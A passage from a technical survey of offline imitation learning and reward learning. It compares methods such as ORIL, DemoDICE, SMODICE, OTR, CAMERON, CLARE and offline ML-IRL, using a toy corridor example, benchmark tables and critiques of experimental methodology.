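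Fixed-length episodes hide the problem, because an agent that succeeds keeps earning reward until time runs out. If the agent could stay at the Goal indefinitely, going there would earn 5 × 0.83 = 4.17 under the plain discriminator, far more than waiting would. Żołna and colleagues describe fixed-length episodes for both the Control Suite (1,000 steps) and the robot arm, so their good results do not show that ORIL's rewards would work on tasks that end at success.

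### When a wrong reward works anyway

The way episodes end can also make a bad reward look good. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed a discriminator's output, D, at 0.5 and trained a policy in Hopper, where a one-legged robot must hop forward and the episode ends if it falls. The reward, −log(1 − D), was therefore the same positive number at every step. Without any demonstrations, the policy reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than cloning, because the agent had to stay upright to keep collecting the reward.

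Li, Misra and colleagues found a stronger version of this effect in offline learning (*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). They trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms, replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. On several standard datasets, some of these policies did much better than cloning, and a few did better than policies trained on the true reward.

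They explain this by the pessimism of offline algorithms, which assign low values to states and actions outside the data. In effect, a sufficiently pessimistic learner solves the following problem:

maximise the given reward, subject to staying within the data for the whole episode

The given reward hardly matters if the only way to stay within the data is to behave well. This happens when recordings of failures stop early. In the Hopper data, each fall ended the recording, so longer episodes had higher returns. Suppose that every recording in the corridor stopped as soon as the agent entered the Trap. The data would then contain no action from the Trap, and a pessimistic learner would avoid the Trap even if the reward were zero everywhere. However, the learner would have no reason to choose the Goal over waiting in the Hall, because the data contain both.

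The effect has limits. On HalfCheetah, a running task whose recordings all last 1,000 steps, policies trained on wrong rewards usually did no better than cloning. The true reward also mattered more when the logs came from several different policies, because such logs contain many ways to stay within the data, good and bad. The exception was data from a near-optimal policy, where staying within the data means copying the expert. Results also depended on the algorithm. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the critic's values for actions outside the log, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on one walking task, whereas two algorithms with stronger guarantees of pessimism did well on several datasets.

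A good policy is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward was good. Li and colleagues recommend training on deliberately wrong rewards as a control, and ORIL's experiments include a partial version of this, using flat rewards. On Slide, policies trained on flat rewards scored 58, compared with 214 for the PU version. The fixed episode length also removes one way the recordings could favour good behaviour, so the learned reward probably did make a difference there. On banana stacking, flat rewards were enough to reach 208, so much of ORIL's score of 257 could come from the log and the policy algorithm.

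### Zero rewards for the log

Zero rewards for unlabelled data can also be wrong and still work, provided that the other data have true rewards and that zero is the lowest possible reward. To analyse when this happens, Yu and colleagues derived a bound that compares the learned policy with the average behaviour in the combined data:

learned return ≥ data's return − reward bias − sampling error + policy improvement

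Adding unlabelled data with a reward of zero increases reward bias, the error from zero rewards that are wrong, but reduces sampling error, which comes from having too few examples of each state. In the bound, sampling error grows with the square of the effective time horizon, 1/(1 − γ), while reward bias grows linearly. Extra data with wrong rewards is therefore most likely to help on long tasks with few labelled steps.

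On the hopping robot, the result depends on the quality of both datasets. Each row below uses 10,000 labelled steps and a million unlabelled ones. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Adding zeros | True rewards throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
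| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

Labelling the unlabelled data with zero reward helped most when its behaviour was much better than the labelled behaviour, even though zero is furthest from the true reward in that case. An offline learner stays close to the data, so better data can outweigh less accurate labels. Zero labels hurt performance when the labelled data was mediocre and the unlabelled data was random. Yu and colleagues reduced the damage by keeping only the unlabelled steps with high conservative value estimates, which raised the score in that case from 9.9 to 33.2.

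An alternative is to train a model on the labelled steps and use it to predict rewards for the rest, but giving the rest a reward of zero usually worked better. In a medium-sized maze with a four-legged robot, the score was 82.7 with zeros, 17.2 with the labelled data alone and 0 with predicted rewards. Across four tasks with doors and drawers, the average success rate was 56% with zeros and 41% with predicted rewards. Predicted rewards worked far better on one of the four, closing a door, with a success rate of 99% compared with 12% for zeros.

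Yu and colleagues argue that zero rewards generally do better because they can be too low but never too high. A learned reward can be too high in some states, and training then steers the policy towards those states. This suggests that a reward model should give low scores to unfamiliar states when it is uncertain.

Low scores alone are not enough, though. Yu and colleagues also tested two methods that, like the plain discriminator, train a classifier with the unlabelled data as negatives, and both scored 0 in the maze. ORIL may have done better with a similar idea because it used CRR to train its policy. Yu and colleagues used CQL, which performed badly with wrong rewards in Li and colleagues' experiments. None of these studies compared CRR and CQL on the same learned rewards, so the difference could also come from the tasks.

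## Rewards from density ratios and visitation matching

ORIL and TGR use one method to learn a reward and another to avoid unseen actions, and the two may not work well together. Distribution correction estimation (DICE) methods derive both from a single objective, which is to visit each state and action as often as the expert does. GAIL has the same objective, but it has to run the learner's policy to measure what it visits, while DICE methods use logged data instead.

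### One objective for the reward and the penalty

Let d_π be the occupancy measure of a policy, rescaled so that its entries sum to 1, and let d_E and d_U be the corresponding frequencies in the expert and unlabelled data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(d_π ‖ d_E) = E_π[ log(d_π / d_E) ]

It is zero only if the two are identical, and infinite if the policy goes somewhere the expert never does. Multiplying and dividing by d_U inside the logarithm splits it in two:

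KL(d_π ‖ d_E) = KL(d_π ‖ d_U) − E_π[ log(d_E / d_U) ]

Minimising the divergence from the expert is therefore the same as solving

maximise over π: E_π[ log(d_E / d_U) ] − KL(d_π ‖ d_U)

The first term is an expected return whose reward is the log density ratio, log(d_E / d_U). The second penalises the policy for straying from the logged data. A discriminator can supply the reward, because its optimal output R* satisfies log(R* / (1 − R*)) = log(d_E / d_U).

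| | Start | Hall | Goal | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_E / p_U | 0.63 | 0.83 | 5 | 0 |
| Log ratio | −0.47 | −0.18 | 1.61 | −∞ |

Unlike R*, the log ratio is negative wherever visits are less frequent under the expert than in the logged data. Leaving the penalty aside, waiting in the Hall forever now earns −0.18 / 0.2 = −0.91 and going on earns 1.8 × 1.61 = 2.90, so there is no longer an incentive to wait in this example.

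The penalty is also needed, because the log ratio alone does not guarantee that the expert's policy scores highest. A policy that always follows S, H, H, G has state frequencies of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. Its average reward is 0.19 and its divergence from the log is 0.37, for a total of −0.17. The expert's route has an average reward of 0.64 and a divergence of 0.64, for a total of 0, which is the highest possible. The log's frequencies appear in both the reward and the divergence and cancel, so the best policy is the expert's whatever else the log contains.

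### Solving for the visits first

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *DemoDICE*, add a second penalty, with weight α, for moving away from the data as a whole. Their objective is −KL(d_π ‖ d_E) − α KL(d_π ‖ d_U), which the identity turns into

E_π[ r(s, a) ] − (1 + α) KL(d_π ‖ d_U), with r = log(d_E / d_U)

Both terms still depend on where the learner's policy goes. Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, set out how DemoDICE avoids running it:

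1. Train a discriminator on state-action pairs and convert its output to r.
2. Treat the visit frequencies d(s, a) as the unknowns, in place of the policy. They must obey one constraint for each state: the visits to it must equal the visits that flow in from the starting distribution and from other states. This makes the problem convex, so it has no false optima to get stuck in.
3. Attach a multiplier V(s) to each constraint. For any given V, the best frequencies have a closed form, and substituting it leaves a problem in V alone.
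4. Use the solution to weight every logged step, and clone the log with those weights.

The problem in V, known as the dual, is

minimise over V: (1 − γ) E over starting states of [ V(s) ] + (1 + α) log E over D_U of [ exp( A(s, a) / (1 + α) ) ]

where A(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ] − V(s). Everything in it can be estimated from recorded steps. V plays the part of a value function and A that of an advantage. The weight of a logged step, called its importance weight, is

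w(s, a) = d*(s, a) / d_U(s, a) ∝ exp( A(s, a) / (1 + α) )

where d* are the best frequencies. The policy then maximises E over D_U of [ w(s, a) log π(a|s) ].

This looks like CRR's exponential filter with a temperature of 1 + α. But the calculation evaluates V only at the recorded state and the one that followed it, so it can't include an overestimated value for an unseen action, whereas CRR's critic can.

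In the corridor, when a policy matches the demonstration, the weight of each logged move is its share of the demonstration's moves divided by its share of the log's moves. The weight is 1 for entering the Hall and 5 for entering the Goal or staying there. Waiting and entering the Trap get 0 because the expert never did either. Cloning with these weights recovers the expert's route exactly.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues list DemoDICE among the methods that require unstable adversarial training between two networks. That seems unfair, since Kim and colleagues introduced DemoDICE's convex problem to replace such training.

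### Matching states when the actions are missing

DemoDICE needs to know which actions the expert took. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, drop this requirement. Their method, SMODICE, matches only how often the expert visits each state, so the demonstration could be a video or a recording of a different robot. The discriminator sees states alone, and the reward is log(d_E(s) / d_U(s)), as in the table. (Their paper prints the discriminator's optimum with the expert and the log swapped, which would reverse the sign of the reward.)

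The log must still contain the actions that lead to those states, so SMODICE keeps the penalty on state-action pairs. With this penalty, the objective is an upper bound on the divergence between state frequencies, and the gap is the difference between the policy's choice of actions and the actions in the log.

In the corridor, the expert's own policy has a state divergence of 0, but its bound is 0.52, mostly because only one in five recorded moves from the Hall enters the Goal. A policy that waits in the Hall one time in five has a bound of 0.47. Minimising the bound therefore favours a policy that occasionally waits, although the expert never did. This bias towards the logged actions grows as good actions become rarer in the log.

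α creates the same pull in DemoDICE. To reduce it, *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2023) replaces DemoDICE's KL penalty with a looser one, and reports an average gain of over 30% across 22 settings where the additional data were very poor.

Ma and colleagues also generalise the penalty to other measures of divergence. The exponential in the KL version can make training numerically unstable. The χ² version instead weights each step by max(0, A + 1), which grows linearly with the advantage A and drops any step whose advantage is below −1. They suggest choosing between the two versions without running a policy, by watching the cloning loss at the start of training. An early jump in this loss was associated with poor policies on the tasks where the choice mattered most, probably because the weights had favoured the varied, low-quality data, which is harder to clone.

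### Where the log has no expert states

All of this assumes coverage, meaning that d_U is above zero wherever d_E is. If the one success were removed from the corridor's log, the Goal would occur only in the demonstration. Its log ratio and the penalty for going there would both be infinite, so the objective would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The log would also contain no move into the Goal for the weights to select.

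Ma and colleagues say they need the condition for the mathematics but not in practice. One remedy is to include the demonstrations in the log. Chu and colleagues describe D_U as the union of the expert and the imperfect data. Adding the demonstration to the four remaining episodes restores the original table's frequencies of 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20, so every reward except the Trap's is finite again.

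Pooling works less well in a large task. If the logged data never comes near the expert's route, only the demonstration's own steps can get much weight, and the method amounts to cloning a handful of demonstrations. Nothing in the data then shows how to return to the route after a mistake. If demonstration frames never recur in the logged data, they all have the same exact ratio, 1 divided by the demonstrations' share of the pool, so the logarithm of the ratio is as uninformative as a flat reward.

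Later papers treat the coverage assumption as the family's main weakness. Sikchi and colleagues, in *Dual RL*, argue that it greatly limits earlier methods in practice, and propose a method that learns from arbitrary logs without a discriminator. *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* argues that existing DICE methods either assume strict coverage or add a penalty that hinders the policy. Its method, ReDICE, removes the assumption by matching mixtures of distributions.

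A mixture can help by adding an equal share of the logged data to both the learner's and the expert's visitation frequencies. The two mixtures match only if the learner and the expert match, but the expert's mixture is above zero throughout the data, so the penalty for visiting the Trap is finite. ReDICE's reported results are the best in this family so far, on standard robotics benchmarks and a real maritime navigation task. Its advantage is clearest when expert data are scarce.

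### How well visitation matching works

Ma and colleagues gave SMODICE one expert episode, without its actions, on each of four simulated locomotion tasks. The offline dataset combined up to 200 expert episodes with about a million random steps, so 9% to 17% of its steps were expert behaviour. SMODICE reached or nearly reached expert performance on all four tasks. DemoDICE, which was given the expert's actions, did about as well. ORIL failed to learn on some tasks and ended with a worse policy on the others.

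The methods differed more on two harder tasks. In a kitchen task with a robot arm, DemoDICE's performance soon collapsed, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. In a maze with a four-legged robot, ORIL did better than SMODICE. But when the team reversed the direction of half the successful recordings, ORIL's performance collapsed and SMODICE came out ahead, although every method did worse than before.

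They then replaced the expert with one that had a different body, and measured how far each method's best score fell.

| Change to the expert | SMODICE | ORIL |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot with half the torso length | 70.7% | 91.8% |
| Four-legged robot with shortened front legs | 3.3% | 42.2% |
| Maze demonstrated by a moving point | 29.7% | 72.7% |
| Average | 34.5% | 68.9% |

Both methods used the same kind of discriminator, so the difference probably comes from the penalty, which restricts SMODICE to actions that the logged data covers.

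The demonstrations can be reduced even further, to a set of 300 successful end states. Learning from these amounts to matching an imaginary expert who reaches success immediately. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, SMODICE scored 100 at moving a kettle and 60.3 at operating a microwave, while DemoDICE, adapted to use only states, scored 0 and 0.1.

As a control, Ma and colleagues also set every reward to zero and kept the penalty. The method then performed much worse and gave the expert steps lower weights, which suggests that the density ratio had contributed to its performance. Li and colleagues recommend this sort of check.

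The comparison with ORIL is less conclusive. Ma and colleagues trained ORIL's policy with TD3+BC, which adds a behaviour-cloning term to the standard TD3 algorithm, instead of CRR, which ORIL originally used. Each result comes from three seeds. The logs also mixed expert behaviour with random actions, which are easier to tell apart than good and mediocre attempts.

### A reward from optimal transport

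A reward can also come from comparing episodes directly, with no discriminator to train. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, do this with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Their method, optimal transport reward labelling (OTR), handles each logged episode separately:

1. Compute the cost c(s_t, s′_u) between every state s_t in the logged episode and every state s′_u in the demonstration. The team used the cosine distance between state vectors.
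2. Give each logged step an equal share of the episode's mass, and each demonstration step an equal share of the demonstration's.
3. Find the matching μ that moves the first onto the second at the lowest total cost.
4. Set each step's reward to minus its own share of that cost, r(s_t) = −Σ_u c(s_t, s′_u) μ(t, u).
5. Pass the rewards through an exponential function to put them in a suitable range, and run any offline reinforcement learning algorithm.

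With several demonstrations, OTR compares the episode with each one and keeps the rewards from the best match.

For the corridor, let the cost be 0 between identical states and 1 between different ones, and let repeated states share their cost equally. Before the exponential, the rewards are:

| Logged episode | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| S, H, G, G | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| S, S, H, H | −0.125 at every step | −0.5 |
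| S, H, T, T | 0, 0, −0.25, −0.25 | −0.5 |
| S, S, H, T (twice) | −0.125, −0.125, 0, −0.25 | −0.5 |

The logged success gets the highest possible reward, and would even if every other episode in the log were also a success. OTR compares each episode only with the demonstration, so it avoids the false negatives that affect a discriminator. It also penalises loitering in the Hall, because the demonstration has only one Hall step and OTR has to match any extra ones to the Goal.

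This approach has drawbacks. The same state can earn different rewards in different episodes, as the Hall does here. The matching also ignores order, so an episode that passed through the expert's states backwards would earn the maximum reward, unless the state includes something that reveals direction, such as velocity. The cost function also has to reflect the task. A cosine distance between joint positions may do so, but one between raw camera images probably would not.

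Luo and colleagues tested OTR on nine standard locomotion logs, with ten seeds each. All the reward-labelling methods used implicit Q-learning (IQL) for policy training. The table shows the sum of normalised scores across the logs, where a score of 100 on each log represents expert performance.

| Method | 1 demonstration | 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-style labels for the log | 494.9 | 575.8 |
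| DemoDICE | 585.3 | 589.3 |
| ORIL | 588.5 | 618.3 |
| OTR | 685.5 | 694.3 |
| True rewards | 692.4 | 692.4 |

With a single demonstration, OTR performed about as well as training with the true rewards. It scored a total of 384 on a set of mazes, compared with 378 for the true rewards, and 122 on tasks with a robotic hand, compared with 118. Labelling a million steps took about a minute.

OTR's lead over ORIL in total score is uneven across the nine logs. ORIL scored higher on four of them, and about two thirds of OTR's advantage came from one Hopper log, where OTR scored 93.2 and ORIL 29.7, with a spread of over 20 points between seeds for both. OTR's exponential function also makes every locomotion reward positive, so some of its success in Hopper may come from rewarding survival, as in the constant-reward test by Kostrikov and colleagues.

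The logged data was easy to learn from, since cloning the top 10% of episodes by true return scored 666.2. Like Żołna and colleagues, Luo and colleagues chose their demonstrations by true return.

DemoDICE and ORIL performed equally well here, although DemoDICE did far better than ORIL in the locomotion tests by Ma and colleagues. The two sets of tests used different logs and a different policy algorithm for ORIL. Rankings from this period therefore depend as much on the test setup as on the reward.

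### Fewer demonstrations and messier logs

Recent work mostly tries to use less expert data, or data that are less neatly sorted. Chu and colleagues' AdaptDICE first runs DemoDICE on data from another robot or simulator (the source), then learns a mapping from the target's states and actions to the source's. It weights each logged step by β w_source + (1 − β) w_target, where w_source and w_target are density ratios and β depends on which currently seems more accurate. With as little as one expert episode from the target, AdaptDICE consistently beat the baselines on simulated locomotion and manipulation.

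A few demonstrations also show only some of the good ways to do a task. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) argues that methods that select behaviour resembling the expert's therefore discard useful data. Its own method selects actions by the states they lead to, and it reports the best results on 20 of 21 benchmarks. In the corridor, this method would keep any move that led back to the expert's route, even from a state the expert never visited.

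The discriminator also introduces error. *A Dual Approach to Imitation Learning from Observations with Offline Datasets* (2024) points out that the discriminator's mistakes at single steps compound during policy training. The paper's method, DILO, skips the discriminator and directly learns how each action affects the policy's later divergence from the expert. This leaves no separate reward to inspect, though the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the multipliers that DICE methods learn to the rewards that OTR assigns.

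*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) also considers a log with no separate expert set. It builds an expert set from stretches of 2, 3, 5 or 10 consecutive actions that a language-based critic has labelled as good. Longer stretches give a purer set. DemoDICE is one of the baselines in these tests. Any method that starts from such a set treats actions the critic wrongly labelled as good as expert demonstrations.

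Density ratios have not replaced simpler reward labels. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) returns to flat rewards and focuses on an offline algorithm, RISE, that can join useful segments from different poor recordings. RISE could use data such as play and failed attempts, and the tests included furniture assembly on a real robot.

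## Updating the cost against the current policy

Jarboui and Perchet object that methods with a fixed reward, such as ORIL and TGR, do only half of inverse reinforcement learning, which alternates between improving the policy and retraining the cost against the improved policy. A fixed cost reflects only the faults that appear in the logged data. If the policy finds another way to get a good score, these methods do not update the cost to penalize it.

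### What an update changes

Their objective is the maximum-entropy one, which looks for a cost that is low for the expert and high for every other policy, minus an extra term ψ(c) that penalises some cost functions more than others. With their choice of ψ, as in GAIL, improving the cost amounts to training a discriminator with outputs between 0 and 1:

maximise over c: E over the policy's visits of [ log c ] + E over the expert's visits of [ log(1 − c) ]

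The best cost is c* = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E), where ρ_π and ρ_E measure how often the policy and the expert visit each state-action pair. The cost is therefore high wherever the policy goes more often than the expert. The first term of the objective is an average over samples from the current policy, which an offline learner cannot collect. The second is an average over the demonstrations. The paper prints a minus sign before the second term, but subtracting it would raise the cost of the expert's steps too.

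In the corridor, the plain discriminator's fixed reward led the learner to wait in the Hall forever. Over four steps, this policy spends a quarter of its time at Start and the rest in the Hall. A discriminator retrained on these visits gives a cost of 0.50 at Start, 0.75 in the Hall and 0 at the Goal. With 1 − c as the reward, waiting forever now earns 1.25 and going on to the Goal earns 1.80, so the learner goes on.

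This correction doesn't last, because the learner now visits the same states as the expert. The next discriminator therefore gives 0.50 at all three, and waiting again earns more than going on (2.50 compared with 0.90). Minimising c directly avoids the problem here because costs stop accumulating when the task ends, so waiting has a total cost of 2.50 and going on has a total cost of 0.90. Jarboui and Perchet minimise a cost, but this has the opposite fault in tasks where a failure also ends the episode.

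### The policy step

They call their algorithm CAMERON. For the policy it uses COMBO, an existing offline method whose name stands for conservative offline model-based policy optimisation. COMBO works as follows:

1. Fit a model of the environment to all the recorded transitions. CAMERON trains seven networks, keeps the five that predict best on held-out data, and picks one at random for each simulated step.
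2. Start from recorded states and run the current policy in the model for a few steps.
3. Train the critic on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps.
4. While doing so, raise the critic's cost estimates for simulated state-action pairs and lower them for recorded ones.

The last step adds a term to the critic's usual loss:

w · ( E over recorded pairs of [ Q ] − E over simulated pairs of [ Q ] )

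Here Q is the estimated future cost and w sets how cautious the learner is. Suppose again that the agent could walk back from the Hall to Start, which nobody in the recordings does. Whenever the policy tries this in the model, the extra term raises the move's estimated cost, which counteracts any underestimate by the critic. COMBO has a theoretical guarantee that its policy improves on the one that produced the recordings, but only as measured by the cost it is given.

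### Estimating where the policy would go

The model could also supply the policy's visits for the cost step, but its errors build up over long simulations. Jarboui and Perchet treat about ten steps as the limit and use five, whereas episodes in their data last up to 1,000 steps. They therefore estimate the visits with a different procedure, which they call Idle.

Idle trains a classifier C to distinguish the state-action pairs that the policy would reach from a state s from pairs drawn at random out of the data. Its best output satisfies

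C / (1 − C) = (how often the policy reaches the pair from s) / (how often the pair occurs in the data)

This is another density ratio, so weighting the recorded pairs by it reproduces the policy's visits. The difficulty is that there are no recordings of the policy to use as positive examples. Idle gets around this with a recursion:

visits from s = (1 − γ) · next pair + γ · visits from the next state

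The update takes the next state from the log, the next action from the policy, and the rest from the classifier's current estimate. A critic learns in much the same way. The recursion can join moves from different episodes, such as the corridor move from Start to the Hall in a failed episode and the move from the Hall to the Goal in the successful one.

A second network, the generator, takes a state and produces pairs that the policy might reach from it. Jarboui and Perchet prove that if the generator is trained against a discriminator until the two reach equilibrium, it reproduces the policy's visits exactly. In early tests, training the classifier first and the generator afterwards was unstable, and doing so every round would have been slow, so they use a single network as both classifier and discriminator.

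CAMERON also samples in two stages. It first draws a state-action pair from the policy's visits with discount γ, then draws another from the visits that follow that pair, with a second discount δ. This gives later steps more weight than they would have under γ alone. With γ = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, the first four steps have weights of 1, 1.30, 1.29 and 1.16, instead of 1, 0.80, 0.64 and 0.51. The experiments used γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.9. Short simulations can cover most of the weight in the second stage, provided that they start from states the policy would reach in the first.

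### The cost buffer

In each round, CAMERON adds samples to a buffer from three sources, in equal shares:

- the log;
- the generator, applied twice, once for each discount;
- five-step simulations in the model, starting from recorded states that the classifier says the policy would reach.

The discriminator then learns to distinguish samples in the buffer from the demonstrations. The buffer keeps samples from earlier rounds, a technique online methods use to stabilise training.

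Including samples from the log keeps the cost informative once the policy is good. Suppose the corridor's learner already matches the expert. Training against its visits alone gives a cost of 0.50 at Start, the Hall and the Goal, and leaves the Trap's cost undefined because neither the learner nor the expert goes there. If a third of the samples come from the log, the costs at those first three states are 0.55, 0.52 and 0.42, and the Trap's cost is 1. This works only because the cost is still partly a fixed comparison with the log, as in ORIL.

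### How well CAMERON works

The experiments use D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots. The demonstrations come from its expert policies. The log combines recordings from a random policy with "medium" ones from a policy trained to about a third of the best performance. There are three tasks, but the main text names only Ant, a four-legged robot, and HalfCheetah. The third is presumably Hopper, since the appendix includes settings for it.

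Jarboui and Perchet tested Idle on 20 policies from an online training run by comparing the states each policy actually visited with the generator's output. Training reduced the discrepancy by a factor of two to three. Estimates with a discount close to 1 took the longest to learn.

They then trained each method with five random seeds and ran each resulting policy for 200 episodes. In box plots of the total cost, CAMERON outperformed ORIL and TGR on every task and was competitive with COMBO trained on the true cost. On HalfCheetah, removing any of the buffer's three sources made the results worse, though removing the log had the smallest effect.

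The way the team chose policies weakens this evidence. Each run lasted 1,500 rounds, and after every round they tested the policy on ten episodes in the true environment and kept the best one so far. That amounts to 15,000 test episodes per run, although the offline setting is supposed to allow none. The paper describes the same selection for every method, so the comparison may still be fair, but picking the best of many noisy policies favours a method whose results fluctuate. The results also don't show how well a learner would perform if it had to stop training without these tests.

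The baselines raise further doubts. TGR used a 50-step cut-off on running tasks, where early and late steps look alike. For ORIL, the final correction in the appendix's PU loss averages over the log instead of the demonstrations. This error makes the loss a weighted version of the plain discriminator's, so it again treats every success in the log as a failure. If the code followed the printed formula, CAMERON was not compared with the version of ORIL that Żołna and colleagues recommend.

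Updating the cost seems to help most when the recordings already contain reasonable behaviour. CAMERON beat ORIL on all the tasks with only medium recordings, but ORIL did slightly better on every task except Ant when the recordings were all random. Jarboui and Perchet attribute the latter result to Idle, which cannot estimate a good policy's visits when the recordings contain little that resembles them.

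### Earlier offline algorithms

Offline algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning existed before CAMERON, so Jarboui and Perchet's description of it as the first is too broad. *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists offline methods going back to 2011, when Klein and colleagues adapted Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to a fixed dataset. In 2016, Herman and colleagues estimated the reward and the environment's dynamics together.

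Some of these methods did not need to train a policy for each candidate reward. Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes one that treats the problem as classification, with the expert's states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. The classifier scores each action by its long-run value, written as a weighted sum of features, and the same weights define the reward. Most of the early methods required someone to supply the features, though a 2014 method by Piot and colleagues did not. The narrower claim that CAMERON was the first to alternate a GAIL-style discriminator with offline policy training on neural networks is more plausible.

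Alternating between cost and policy updates is not enough by itself. As a baseline, Yue and colleagues used COMBO within ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, without Idle or a buffer containing the log. This baseline scored between −525 and 114 across twelve combinations of task and dataset, while experts score between about 3,600 and 10,700. They did not test CAMERON, so it's unclear how much CAMERON's additions would have helped.

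### CLARE: weighting the data by model uncertainty

Yue and colleagues worry about reward extrapolation error, meaning that a learned reward can be badly wrong in states that the demonstrations don't cover. Their method, CLARE, also alternates between policy and reward, and gets all of the policy's visits from a learned model. Its reward step minimises

Z · E over simulated steps of [ r ] − E over D_E of [ r ] − E over all data of [ b(s, a) · r ] + Z · ψ(r)

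where b is a weight for each recorded step, Z is 1 plus the average weight, and ψ(r) = r². This lowers the reward of steps that the policy takes in the model, and raises it on the demonstrations and on any recorded step with a positive weight. With all weights at zero, the loss is the ordinary maximum-entropy one. The r² term selects among the rewards that fit equally well by preferring small values.

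The weights come from a bound on how much worse the learned policy can be than the expert:

J(expert) − J(π) ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · (model error where π goes) + 2 · (distance from π's simulated visits to the demonstrations) + 2 · (distance from the demonstrations to the expert's true visits)

Here J is an average reward per step, between −1 and 1, so the left side cannot exceed 2. At the γ of 0.99 used in the experiments, the model error is multiplied by 198, so an average error of just over 1% pushes the right side above 2 and makes the bound uninformative. The bound is still useful for showing the trade-off between matching the demonstrations and avoiding states where the model is unreliable, since a policy that copies the demonstrations exactly may have to pass through such states.

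CLARE measures unreliability by the largest variance that any of its models predicts for the next state, and compares it with a threshold u. Demonstration steps above the threshold get a negative weight that cancels their contribution to the loss. CLARE spreads the weight removed from them evenly over all recorded steps below the threshold, whether from the expert or the log.

This rule depends on how reliable the model is for a step, not on whether the step is good. Suppose that in the corridor the model is reliable only for moves that occur at least three times in the six recordings. The expert's moves into the Goal and within it occur twice each, so CLARE drops them. Their weight goes to the twelve remaining reliable moves, three of which enter the Trap. The learner's target then includes the Trap and excludes the Goal. If two occurrences were enough, all the expert's moves would count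 as reliable and CLARE would match the expert.

In experiments with seven seeds and 10,000 recorded steps, CLARE scored highest in 11 of the 12 combinations. When half the steps came from an expert and half from a random policy, it scored 2,874 on Walker2d, a two-legged walking task. IQ-Learn, which learns a Q-function that implies both a reward and a policy, scored 257, and cloning scored 18. But the team chose the value of u that scored best for each combination, which again requires testing in the true environment. In a separate comparison on the same Walker2d data, CLARE scored 2,990 with u = 0.6 and 1,083 with u = 0.8.

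Further tests measured the effect of the log separately from that of the demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, 5,000 expert steps alone gave a score of 1,714. Adding 5,000 medium steps raised the score to 4,889, while adding 5,000 random steps instead lowered it to 1,114. On the other three tasks, random steps made little difference.

Yue and colleagues also tested the reward separately from the offline policy, which Jarboui and Perchet did not do. They trained a new policy online in the true environment, using CLARE's reward instead of the true one. Training went well and was steadier than with the true reward. This is better evidence about the reward than an offline score, although the data came from the same environment.

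### Maximum likelihood in a learned world

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, start from a different question, namely which reward makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. Their method, offline maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning (offline ML-IRL), has two levels:

- Upper level: choose the reward parameters θ that maximise E over D_E of [ Σ_t γ^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ].
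- Lower level: let π_θ be the policy that maximises the discounted sum of r_θ(s, a) + U(s, a) + entropy in a model learned from the log.

U is a negative number that grows in size with the model's uncertainty, so the policy avoids places where the log has little data. Solving the lower level completely for every θ would be slow. The algorithm instead improves the policy a little, simulates one episode with it in the model, and compares this with one expert episode:

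change in θ ∝ (reward gradient summed over the expert's episode) − (reward gradient summed over the simulated episode)

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this update is the same as that of Ziebart and colleagues, except that it uses a learned model instead of their road map.

The method has three guarantees. First, the log has to cover only the state-action pairs that the expert visits, and the number of transitions needed grows with the number of these pairs times the number of states the expert visits. In the corridor, the log has to cover only three moves and could leave out the Trap. Second, the alternating procedure converges to a point where small changes in θ no longer help. Third, every such point is optimal if the reward is linear in known features, but this isn't guaranteed for a neural network.

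These guarantees concern how well the resulting policy explains the expert's actions, not whether r_θ is the expert's reward. The policy depends on r_θ and the penalty U only through their sum, so a sufficiently flexible reward could cancel the penalty by adding a bonus wherever the expert went and the model is uncertain. The bonus would do no harm in this model, but it would reflect gaps in the log and would carry over if the reward were used elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues limit the size of the reward in their analysis, which restricts this effect but doesn't rule it out.

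They tested the method with 5,000 expert samples and six seeds. "Medium-expert" logs mix medium and expert recordings.

| Log | Task | Offline ML-IRL | Cloning the demonstrations | CLARE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Hopper | 2,453 | 2,801 | 3,015 | 3,512 |
| Medium | HalfCheetah | 7,641 | 4,472 | 841 | 12,175 |
| Medium | Walker2d | 3,989 | 2,329 | 237 | 5,384 |
| Medium-expert | Hopper | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,350 | 3,512 |
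| Medium-expert | HalfCheetah | 11,231 | 4,472 | 623 | 12,175 |
| Medium-expert | Walker2d | 4,201 | 2,329 | 960 | 5,384 |

With a third kind of log included, offline ML-IRL had the highest average in six of nine cases. The other three were all on Hopper, and it was within 1% of the best in two of them. It came closest to the expert with the medium-expert logs, as the coverage result predicts.

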